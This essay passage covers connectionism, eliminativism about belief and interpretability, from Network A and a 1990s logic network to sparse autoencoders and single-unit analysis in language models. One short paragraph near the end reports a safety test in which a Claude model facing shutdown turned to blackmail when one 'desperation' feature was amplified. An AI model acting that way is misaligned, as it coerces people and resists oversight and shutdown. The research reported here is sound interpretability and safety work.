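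Statements like this support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. Some true generalisations do not, such as "all the coins in my pocket are dimes", because a penny would not become a dime if I put it there. Our network passes Clark's test, because if dogs had been the subject, the arm would have pointed at the dogs. We can know this without knowing any of the activations.

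A symbolist will want more, because a look-up table would support the same counterfactual without reasoning. Clark's standard justifies saying that the network pointed at the cats because cats were the subject, but it doesn't show whether the steps in between had any meaning. Green and Vervaeke would add that Clark gave up too much, because if the belief is proportional to the action, it causes the action as well as explaining it.

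### What remains in dispute

Green and Vervaeke thought their proposal could dissolve most of the debate. Symbolists and connectionists were explaining different effects of the same events, though they appeared to have rival theories of the same facts. Psychologists had never agreed on which effects their science should explain, so each side could keep treating its own as the only ones that mattered. According to Green and Vervaeke, Fodor could dismiss the level of units only by defining psychology so narrowly that it excluded much of perception.

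They are right about cases like the arm, where one person asks about the choice of picture and another about the strength of a signal. But symbolists also make claims about what happens between the question and the answer. The arm could have moved because cats were the subject even if no meaningful steps connected the two. Proportionality can justify calling the symbolic state a cause of the action, but it does not show that there were meaningful steps in between.

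It also doesn't settle Smolensky's original disagreement with Fodor and Pylyshyn. When the circuit network gets a contradictory question and gives an answer that breaks Ohm's law, a symbolist expects to find some further rule that the network was following. Smolensky expected that no complete set of such rules exists, and that we have to look at the units to predict what the network will do. If Smolensky is right, the symbolic state is not adequate for that answer, and by Yablo's conditions the better cause is the state of the units. We can find out only by examining particular networks to see how far their symbolic descriptions hold.

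## Two small networks opened up: how much of a network has to be interpreted?

Two small networks from the 1990s show what such an examination can reveal. Philosophers built one of them and concluded that, if human memory works the same way, nobody has beliefs. Researchers analyzed the other and found something very like a textbook rule of logic inside it.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained their network, which they called Network A, to tell true statements about animals from false ones. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encode the animal and eight the property, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 followed by 00001111. Training by back-propagation continued until every true statement gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. These are the 16 statements, with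 a dash for combinations that were not in the training set:

| Property | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |

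The trained network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which it had never been given. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 statements plus "fish have eggs". Almost all of its weights differed from Network A's, and the researchers could not point to any part of Network B that held the extra fact.

### The argument that there are no beliefs

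We normally explain what people do by what they believe and want. Philosophers call this everyday theory folk psychology. Eliminativists think a better theory will have no place for beliefs and desires, just as modern chemistry has no place for phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated what folk psychology assumes with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reached this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, from his belief about the train, or from both. We assume that there is a fact about which it was, even if nobody ever finds out. The argument then goes like this:

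1. If there are beliefs, each is a separate state with a meaning, and it can help to cause one conclusion while playing no part in another.
2. No unit, weight or bias in Network A stores just one statement. Each helps to store many.
3. Every answer depends on many units, weights and biases at once.
4. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur helped to cause a particular answer.
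5. So nothing in Network A is a belief.
6. If human memory is like Network A, people have no beliefs, and beliefs cannot explain what people do.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional, and took no position on whether memory really is like this. They also recognised that a new theory can correct an old one without showing that the things it described don't exist, as Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets. They said it is a judgment call whether a network's states are too unlike beliefs to count as beliefs.

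Ramsey and colleagues had a second reason for thinking the difference was deep. Folk psychology generalises about everyone who believes that dogs have fur. Networks A and B both store this information, and countless other networks could too, but they held that a connectionist could not describe anything that all these networks have in common.

A network has a pattern of activity over its hidden units for a statement only while it is processing that statement. For "dogs have fur", the pattern in Network A is 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages). Beliefs last longer than this, since you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, so it is hard to identify a belief with its pattern. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all the dispositions depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one was active while another was not.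 They admitted that finding a hidden code with a separate place for each statement would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

### Looking for the wrong propositions

The table of codes suggests a shorter description of what Network A had to learn. Every property of dogs and cats has at least four 1s in its code, while every property of fish has two. The correct answer is therefore "true" for a fish if the property has fewer than four 1s, and for any other animal if it has four or more. This rule gives the right answer for all 16 statements and for the two new ones about cats. It also works for "fish have eggs", because the code for eggs, 11001000, has three 1s.

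We can build a network that follows this rule with only two hidden units. Let n be the number of 1s in the property's code, and let f be the activation of the third input unit, which is 1 for fish and 0 for dogs and cats. Then

h₁ is on if n − 10f − 3.5 > 0

h₂ is on if 10f − n − 6.5 > 0

and the output is on if either hidden unit is on. For "dogs have fur", n is 4 and f is 0, so h₁ has a total of 0.5 and comes on. For "fish have legs", the totals are −9.5 and −0.5, so both units stay off and the answer is "false".

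No part of this network stores "dogs have fur", so step 2 of the argument is true of it. But h₁ means that a dog or cat has a property typical of such animals, and h₂ means the same for fish. If we removed h₁, the network would reject every true statement about dogs and cats but still answer correctly about fish. The two units, with the weights into them, are quite good candidates for two general beliefs, each of which contributes to only some answers. Step 5 therefore doesn't follow from step 2. A network might not store the particular statements it was trained on, just as a person who knows that mammals have fur need not store a separate fact about dogs.

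Nothing here shows that Network A works like the hand-built version, since many settings of its 73 weights and biases would give the same 16 answers. But Ramsey and colleagues looked for 16 separate facts and did not search for more general ones, so their failure to find the 16 does not show that the hidden units have no meaning.

### Regions instead of lists of numbers

Smolensky objected in 1995 that Ramsey and colleagues had found no beliefs because they had looked only at lists of numbers. If we treat the numbers as the coordinates of a point in space, we can mark out regions that represent particular beliefs.

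We can apply this idea to the weights and biases of Network A, which together specify a point in a space of 73 dimensions. The points that give an output above 0.9 for "dogs have fur" make up a region of this space. Network A lies in that region, and in the regions for "cats have fur" and the other true statements. A network of the same size trained on different examples may have quite different weights and still lie in the region for "dogs have fur". Lying in that region is then a lasting state that the two networks share, even when neither is processing anything.

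The weakness of this proposal is that we found the region by looking at the answers. Saying that Network A is in the region for "dogs have fur" adds nothing to saying that it answers "true" when given that statement. A look-up table would have an equivalent region.

Better evidence comes from the hidden units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell showed that networks with different structures, trained on the same task, develop strongly similar activation patterns. Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between patterns within each network, so the networks did not need to have the same number of units. Giving the same correct answers does not guarantee this similarity, so the result counts against the claim that such networks have nothing in common. The encyclopedia also reports Nicholas Shea's (2007) proposal that clusters of activation patterns, rather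 than single patterns or units, carry the content.

None of this solves Clouseau's problem, because Network A is in all the regions at once with the same 73 numbers. We still need a sense in which one stored fact can be at work while another, stored in the same weights, is not.

### Deleting one memory from shared weights

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, built a network as a counterexample to the assumption behind step 4, that if the weights storing one fact are active, then so is every other fact stored in them. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes their network as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

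An even simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose an output unit has two weights and no bias, and just adds up its weighted inputs. We want it to give 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). We can store each memory as a pair of numbers and add the pairs:

(1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (2, 1)

With weights of 2 and 1, the input (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the input (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights take part in both answers. But the second memory contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the first answer, so in that sense it plays no role there. Subtracting it changes both weights to 1.5. The first input still gives 3, and the second now gives 0. This deletes one memory and leaves the other intact, although neither had a weight of its own.

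William Ramsey replied that no feature of Forster and Saidel's network was both causally separate and truly distributed. (He was more inclined to agree with them about what different networks have in common.) Network B contains an example of a separate feature that is not truly distributed. The code for eggs begins with 11, and the codes for all the other properties begin with 00, so the ninth input unit is on only for eggs. By changing the four weights from that unit to the hidden units, we could give every hidden unit the same total for "fish have eggs" as for "fish have legs". The network would then answer "false" to "fish have eggs", and its answers to the other 16 statements would not change.

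So we can delete the 17th fact from Network B, but only because the code reserves an input unit for eggs. The change might also affect the answer to "dogs have eggs". Ramsey could fairly object that these four weights are not distributed. That objection is less convincing for the unit with two weights, where the memory we deleted was spread over both. Ramsey would have to say that (0.5, −0.5) is not really there, since the only weights are 2 and 1. This is the same dispute as the one over whether "cats" is present in a tensor product.

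The two memories separate completely because their inputs are perpendicular and the output is a plain sum. Network A meets neither condition, because "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" share six of their eight active input units and the hidden units transform their totals. The example therefore refutes the general principle that shared weights make all memories equally active, but it does not show that we could separate the memories in Network A.

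Egan thought the argument failed even without a counterexample. It assumes that a representation can cause something only if it is a separate part of the network, and Ramsey and colleagues never argued for this. In genetics, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct effect, but the chemical structure that realises it may be of no special interest to biochemists. A belief could similarly be a separate state in folk psychology without being one in the theory of networks. Egan also saw no need for a single account of all beliefs. The weights and the history of learning might explain the beliefs a person holds but isn't using, and the hidden activations might explain the ones in use.

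This answers the kangaroo example well, but it isn't enough for Clouseau's case. If there is a fact about whether he used the hotel or the train, something in his brain must have been different in the two cases. Network A cannot show what that difference was, because it does no reasoning of this kind. It receives one statement and outputs one number, and never infers a statement from two others. The Stanford Encyclopedia also says that networks that only pass activation forward, as Network A does, are too weak to explain even short-term memory. Network A's lack of separate beliefs is therefore weak evidence about a system that can draw a conclusion from one belief and ignore another.

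### Sorting activations into bands

In 1989, Smolensky and Michael Mozer joked that what you see inside a network is "a big pile of goo". Six years later, the philosopher István Berkeley and four colleagues published a way to look for order in it. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes how they applied it to a network that judged 576 short logical inferences, a task devised by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units. Given two premises and a conclusion, it had to identify the kind of inference and say whether it was valid. The four kinds were:

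| Kind of inference | Valid example |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B. A. Therefore B. |
| Modus tollens | If A then C. Not C. Therefore not A. |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A. Not D. Therefore A. |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both C and D. C. Therefore not D. |

Berkeley and colleagues used special units called value units. An ordinary unit becomes more active as its total input x rises, but a value unit responds most strongly when the total is close to a particular value μ. In a common version, its output is

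f(x) = e^(−π(x − μ)²)

This is 1 when x equals μ, 0.04 when x is one unit away in either direction, and practically zero when x is two units away. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training example again, and record the activation of each hidden unit.
3. For each hidden unit, plot one dot per example along a line from low to high activation. Shift the dots up or down at random so that they don't hide one another.
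4. Look for bands, which are groups of dots with clear gaps between them.
5. For each band, look for "definite features" of the inputs that produced it. A definite feature is either an input unit that has the same value for every example in the band, or a pair of input units that always agree or always disagree.

Here are the results for two of the ten hidden units. The activations are means for unit 8 and medians for unit 3.

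| Unit and band | Inferences | Activation | What the inferences have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, band A | 192 | 0.03 | The connective is "or" |
| 8, band B | 192 | 0.11 | The connective is "if … then" |
| 8, band C | 192 | 0.82 | The connective is "not both … and" |
| 3, band A | 456 | 0.00 | No definite features |
| 3, band B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is "or"; the first letter is negated in the first premise; the second premise is about the second letter and the conclusion about the first, and neither is negated |
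| 3, band C | 86 | 0.99 | The second premise is about the second letter and the conclusion about the first |

(The figures for unit 3 add up to 554 rather than 576, so at least one of them is probably a misprint.)

Unit 8 is as easy to interpret as any part of a symbolic program, since its three bands correspond exactly to the three connectives. Berkeley notes in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that any network that solves this task has to respond to the connective. We could therefore have predicted that the information would be somewhere in the hidden layer, but not that one unit would separate all three connectives so cleanly.

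Unit 3 was more typical. Its band B has a strangely specific description, but we can work out that all 12 inferences in it are invalid. Each has the form "Not A or B. B. Therefore A" or "Not A or not B. B. Therefore A". If A is false and B is true, the premises of both forms are true but the conclusion is false. The unit may help the network reject this particular mistake.

### The network's rule for modus ponens

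Every valid modus ponens inference put units 2, 7 and 8 in their band B and the other seven units in their band A. Berkeley and colleagues combined the definite features of these ten bands into a rule that they could compare with the one in logic textbooks.

| Condition for a valid modus ponens | Textbook | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| The second premise has the same letter as the "if" part | yes | yes |
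| The conclusion has the same letter as the "then" part | yes | yes |
| The second premise and the "if" part are both negated or both not negated | yes | yes |
| The conclusion and the "then" part are both negated or both not negated | yes | no |

The missing condition rules out "If A then B. A. Therefore not B". According to Berkeley, the network did not need it because the training set was restricted. Evidently no inference in that set met the first four conditions and failed the fifth, so the network could get every answer right without using the last sign.

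This difference makes the rule easy to test. If the network follows the four conditions, it should accept "If A then B. A. Therefore not B" as valid. If it rejects the inference, it must be responding to something that the bands do not show. Retesting it on the original 576 inferences cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the two rules agree on all of them.

The success with modus ponens is considerable, since nobody gave the network a rule. We can check an inference without the traditional rules by trying every combination of true and false for its letters and looking for one that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Berkeley's suggestion in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that those rules might be the only way to determine validity is therefore probably wrong. This makes the close match with the textbook a discovery about this network that we could not have inferred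 from its correct answers.

### What does a silent unit mean?

Unit 3 is in its uninterpreted band for most of the inferences, including every valid modus ponens. This looks like a serious gap by the symbolist standard, which requires a meaning for every state. Berkeley and colleagues disagreed. They often found bands like this near zero activation and concluded that these bands collected all the inputs to which a unit was not sensitive, so on their view unit 3 is at rest during these inferences.

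The arithmetic partly supports them. A unit with an activation of 0 adds nothing to any output unit, whatever its weights are. But an activation near zero can still carry information. In unit 8, it means "or". The output units of the logic network are value units, which respond only when their totals are close to a particular value. If unit 3 had been on during a modus ponens, its contribution might have pushed a total away from that value and changed the answer.

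When unit 3 is inactive, we could take this to mean that the inference is not one the unit responds to, but only if we knew exactly which inferences it does respond to. We can't learn this from the bands, because a definite feature is shared by all the inferences in a band but may also be shared by inferences outside it. For example, all 12 inferences in band B have both features of band C. Band A must also contain inferences whose conclusions are about the first letter. Otherwise, all its inferences would run in the other direction, and the method would have found this as a definite feature.

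The missing conditions may exist, since the method can detect only very simple ones. Suppose a band contained exactly the examples in which an even number of three input units were on: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Each unit is on in some examples and off in others, and no two units always agree or disagree, so the band would have no definite features, although we can describe it in a few words.

An uninterpreted band near zero therefore shows that a systematic account of the network is unfinished, not that it fails. To complete the account, someone would have to find a rule for when unit 3 comes on, and then show that the unit has the right effect on the answers when it is off. If no such rule existed, or if the only one were a list of the inferences, the symbolist would have a real counterexample.

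### What bands cannot show

Berkeley and colleagues designed their method for value units. Ordinary units with S-shaped functions may not produce clear bands, so we can't assume that the method would have worked on Network A. The clear bands in the logic network may partly reflect the choice of units. This limits what we can infer about networks in general, but it doesn't make the interpretation of the logic network wrong.

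The method also relies entirely on correlation. It shows that unit 8's activation depends on the connective, but not that the rest of the network uses unit 8 to identify the connective. Unit 3 is also sensitive to the connective, and the output units might get the information from it or from other hidden units.

We could settle this by presenting "If A then B. A. Therefore B" while forcing unit 8 to an activation of 0.82, its usual value for "not both". If the output units rely on unit 8 for the connective, the network should process the inference as "Not both A and B. A. Therefore B" and classify it as an invalid disjunctive syllogism. If its answer did not change, "connective detector" would still correctly describe when unit 8 is active, but it would not explain the answer.

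The same test would bear on a more general claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey argued in 1997 that we may attribute symbolic representations to networks, but that these attributions play no part in legitimate explanations of what the networks do. If changing unit 8 from "if … then" to "not both" changed the network's answer just as we would predict from the labels, it would be hard to deny that the labels helped to explain the change.

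### Are subsymbols symbols?

Smolensky introduced subsymbols to mark a difference between networks and symbolic programs. Berkeley argued that the logic network makes this difference look smaller. In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defined a symbol as any pattern that can designate or denote something. The activations of unit 8 denote connectives, so they are symbols by this definition. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau replied that real symbols must also have "combinatorial power", and Berkeley accepted that the activations fail this stricter test. He thought there was a prima facie case that networks are symbolic systems, but he did not choose between the definitions.

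The bands combine in one sense, because the ten units together specify the conditions for modus ponens. But unlike words in a language, the bands have fixed slots, and the "if … then" band of unit 8 always fills the same one. The network cannot put one conditional inside another to represent "If (if A then B) then C", and it has no spare input units for a longer premise. It therefore does not meet Harnad's criterion, which requires an interpretation of composite strings as well as of single tokens.

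The case counts more heavily against Smolensky's expectation that single units would have finer meanings than ordinary words. Unit 8 has exactly the meanings a logic teacher would use. Unit 3 is closer to what Smolensky had in mind, since one of its bands responds to a particular form of invalid argument and another to an arrangement of letters. Both units developed in the same network through the same training, so being a hidden unit in a trained network does not determine how fine a unit's meaning is.

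### How each side reads the two networks

Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like their argument. A symbolist who is certain that people have beliefs can accept every step and conclude that human memory is not like Network A. The logic network suits symbolists better, because it learned something close to a rule of inference from examples alone. They would still want the remaining bands interpreted, and evidence that each band has the effect its label suggests.

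Many connectionists see no problem in Network A, because they never expected one part for each fact. They can explain its correct answers about cats by the similarity between the codes for cats and dogs, without deciding whether it has beliefs. The logic network matters more to Smolensky's followers. If its textbook rules were exact and complete, the network would merely implement a symbolic program. If it accepted "If A then B. A. Therefore not B", then, as Smolensky predicted, the textbook rule would be an approximation that holds for familiar inferences and fails for new ones, and the units would explain why.

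An eliminativist can accept everything that Berkeley and colleagues found. Their bands describe the inference the network is currently processing, and Ramsey and colleagues had already denied that such passing patterns are beliefs. But the eliminativist's case also depends on networks like Network A having no hidden code, and the main evidence for that was that nobody could see one in the weights. Glancing at the logic network's weights would not have revealed its rule for modus ponens either.

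## Features in language models: interpretations that leave a remainder

Berkeley and colleagues read their logic network one hidden unit at a time, and researchers first tried the same with much larger networks. Some units were easy to interpret, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One famous unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls how hard language models looked to interpret in 2023. When Anthropic scored the units of a small language model from 0 to 14, the median unit got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

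The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network has more properties to represent than units, so it represents each property, called a feature, as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a particular mixture of units. The directions can overlap slightly without causing much trouble because only a few features are active at once. If this is right, each unit takes part in many unrelated features, and we should interpret the directions rather than the units.

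### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three features. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, we multiply the layer's activations by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the products.

| Active features | Activations | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Reading of f₃ |
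|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| f₂ | (−0.5, 0.87) | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later units ignore negative readings, the positive readings show which features are active, as long as there are no more than two. When two are active, each reads at only half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are.

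The first unit's activation is the strength of f₁ minus half the combined strength of f₂ and f₃. The second unit's activation is 0.87 times the difference between the strengths of f₂ and f₃. If the features were cat faces, car fronts and French text, neither combination would be a recognizable concept, although each feature's direction represents only that feature.

Three feature directions in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, unlike the role vectors in Smolensky's tensor products, so superposition works only if features are rarely active together.

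### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum:

activation = bias + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + error

*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder whose encoder calculates a strength for every candidate feature, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction error as small as possible, and nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find.

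In our two-unit layer, suppose the activations are (0.9, 0.1) and the autoencoder can use only one feature. The best approximation is f₁ with a strength of 0.9, which leaves an error of (0, 0.1). The squared length of the error is 0.01, about 1% of the activations' squared length of 0.82.

Next, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Researchers can then test the label by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs. In the best-known case, from 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million features of which only about 100 were active at a time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes one feature that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this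 feature, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

Claude itself interpreted the features, and just under half of the 34 million seemed interpretable. Some concepts that Claude must have had were missing. For example, only just over half of London's boroughs had their own feature. A large part of the decomposition therefore has no known meaning, even before we consider the error.

### Measuring the error

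We can measure how much the error matters by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, which leaves the error out, and then running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. That estimate is for replacing one layer, and tracing a chain of features through a model requires replacing several.

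Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. The usual score, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a better model needs more training to improve its loss by the same amount.

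Autoencoders have improved since then. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared several designs on four language models and two image generators, in eight combinations of model and dataset. They scored each design on what they called fidelity and stability. Fidelity measures how small the error is:

fidelity = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

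Stability measures whether features remain distinguishable when several are active together. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign, and let K be the largest number of features active at once. Hu and colleagues proved that we can always tell the features apart if

μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

In our two-unit layer, the ordinary overlap between any two directions is ½. The layer passes if only one feature is ever active, because the limit is then 1, but it fails if two can be active, because the limit falls to ⅓. As the table above shows, f₁ + f₂ then has the same activations as f₃ with a strength of −1. Hu and colleagues adjusted the measure of overlap to suit each network's activations, and they call features that meet the condition representational atoms. A perfect stability score means that even the most overlapping directions meet the condition when the most features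 are active.

These are the average scores, out of 100, for six layers of the language model Gemma 2 9B on text from Wikipedia. The designs differ in how they decide which features are active.

| Autoencoder | Rule for activity | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (ready-made, larger version) | a threshold for each feature | 70.8 | 89.0 |
| ReLU | any positive strength | 74.3 | 89.5 |
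| TopK | the 50 largest strengths | 87.4 | 49.3 |
| JumpReLU | a threshold for each feature | 93.4 | 97.9 |
| BiJumpReLU | a positive and a negative threshold for each feature | 96.8 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations. Its lowest fidelity was 85.5, on an older image generator. Single units are the activations themselves, so they rarely have a problem with fidelity, but their stability was low.

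The error in the best case is therefore about 3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 29% for Gemma Scope. Some of this improvement may be due to the training data, since Gemma Scope learned from general text. A small error can also have a large effect. If a later unit multiplied the second activation in our example by 100, the error of 0.1 would become 10. Fidelity weights every direction equally, so we still need Bushnaq's kind of test to find out what the missing 3% does.

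### Would a second run find the same features?

Stability in this sense compares directions within a single run, so it does not show whether another run would find the same ones. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite earlier experiments in which the same autoencoder found very different features in the same data when it started from different random numbers. An engineer who used each set of features to suppress "the same" concept would change the model in different ways.

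Squires and Ravikumar explain why data alone may not settle which interpretation is right. In one of their examples, a signal in a network is on half the time. It may come from a concept that is present exactly when the signal is on, or from one that is present three quarters of the time and turns the signal on in two thirds of those cases, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. Both theories fit the data perfectly. But when the signal is off, the concept is definitely absent under the first theory and has an even chance of being present under the second. To choose between them, we have to assume something about how often concepts occur or how they produce activations.

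Autoencoders of different sizes also find different features. A larger one may divide a feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is a failure. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which division is the true one, and the best way to divide a network may also depend on what we want to know. This is a good defence of splitting, since a map of countries and a map of provinces can both be right. It is less convincing when two autoencoders of the same size find different features, because they are more like two maps of the same countries with different borders.

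Some features do recur. Stecher and colleagues trained separate autoencoders at seven points during the training of two small language models, and matched features that responded to the same text. In the smaller model, 43% of the features that responded most broadly 1% of the way through training lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In each model, about 50 features persisted through most of the training. Because each autoencoder started from scratch, these features can't be accidents of a single autoencoder's training run.

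The persistent features also strongly affected the model's predictions. When Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 from the smaller model, the loss rose by 0.90, making the correct next token typically about 2.5 times less probable. Removing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow features that were active about as often made no measurable difference. In the larger model, the corresponding increases were 0.52, 0.14 and 0.24. The usual test, which removes one feature at a time, had not revealed the special importance of the persistent features.

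Most of the damage came from features that track byte boundaries, a detail of how computers store text, rather than from features with obvious meanings. A list of the features that are easiest to label may therefore leave out much of what a model needs to work.

### Back to single units

One way to avoid disagreements between autoencoders is to return to interpreting the network's own units, which stay the same from one analysis to the next. Several researchers argued for this in 2026. Cammarata went furthest, arguing that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. The last layer of the image network that inspired the idea of superposition had almost no interpretable units. After ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, units represented broader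 concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata thinks most units with apparently unrelated jobs acquired them step by step. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately and found that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations we count. A unit for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

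*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, concludes that units are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the study found that deleting the weakest 92% of activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. An interpretation that ignores these weak activations therefore leaves a small remainder.

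Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at what units add to a model's output as well as which inputs activate them. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One unit in a Llama model adds "John" both when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. The unit appears to have two unrelated jobs if only its inputs are considered, but it adds the same word in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

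### What the label "green" might mean

Feature labels are ambiguous in the same way. If someone labels a feature "green", they may mean that it responds to green things, that it makes the model more likely to say "green", or that later parts of the model use it as information about the colour. Any of these can be true without the others.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that qualified as "green" features by the usual tests. Both responded to computer code about the colour green, and both promoted words for green. Both were also active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

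The two features differed in which later features they fed. The effective one fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The ineffective one fed features for hex codes, the strings of characters that programmers use to specify colours. The researchers therefore tried another test, asking for the hex value of green. Suppressing the hex feature now changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

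To test whether such information helps in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular question when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
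|---|---|
| Inputs that excite it | 0.457 |
| Inputs and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Inputs and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The model did little better than guessing when it had the usual information. The researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so the labels of ordinary features may be more informative. But the rankings were far from reliable even with all three kinds of information.

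This matters for safety. In one test, a Claude model learned that someone planned to shut it down and that this person was having an affair. Several of the model's features seemed to be about desperation. Strengthening one made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. Those others fed into features about only discussing desperation.

### What makes a feature about bridges?

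Tests like these show what a feature does, but they leave open why it counts as representing one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property it stands for. The direction is the vehicle of the representation, and the property is its content. In these terms, the open question is what gives a vehicle its content.

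Fodor rejected the simple view that a vehicle represents whatever causes it, because that view leaves no room for error. Landau and Keren (2026) explain his objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We could say that the state means "dog" and is mistaken about the horse. But if a state means whatever causes it, we can always say instead that it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and then it is never mistaken. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has the same problem, because other bridges can activate it.

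Another family of theories says that content depends on what a state is for. In the classical version, evolution gives mental states their functions. Critics object that if lightning created an exact copy of a person in a swamp, the copy's states would have no evolutionary history and therefore, according to the theory, no content. Language models did not evolve either, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also give states a function. Landau and Keren favour this approach and stress that a state's content depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. Evidence from use fairly strongly suggests that the bridge feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, since amplifying it made Claude talk about that bridge and not about bridges in general.

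Chalmers thinks a satisfactory theory will need both correlation and use, because correlation is a poor guide outside perception and use often allows several interpretations. Landau and Keren report that larger models contain more accidental correlations between activations and properties, so correlation also becomes less reliable as models grow.

### Concepts are not yet thoughts

Even if every feature were labelled perfectly, a list of the active concepts would not show how they fit together. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same point with their example about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

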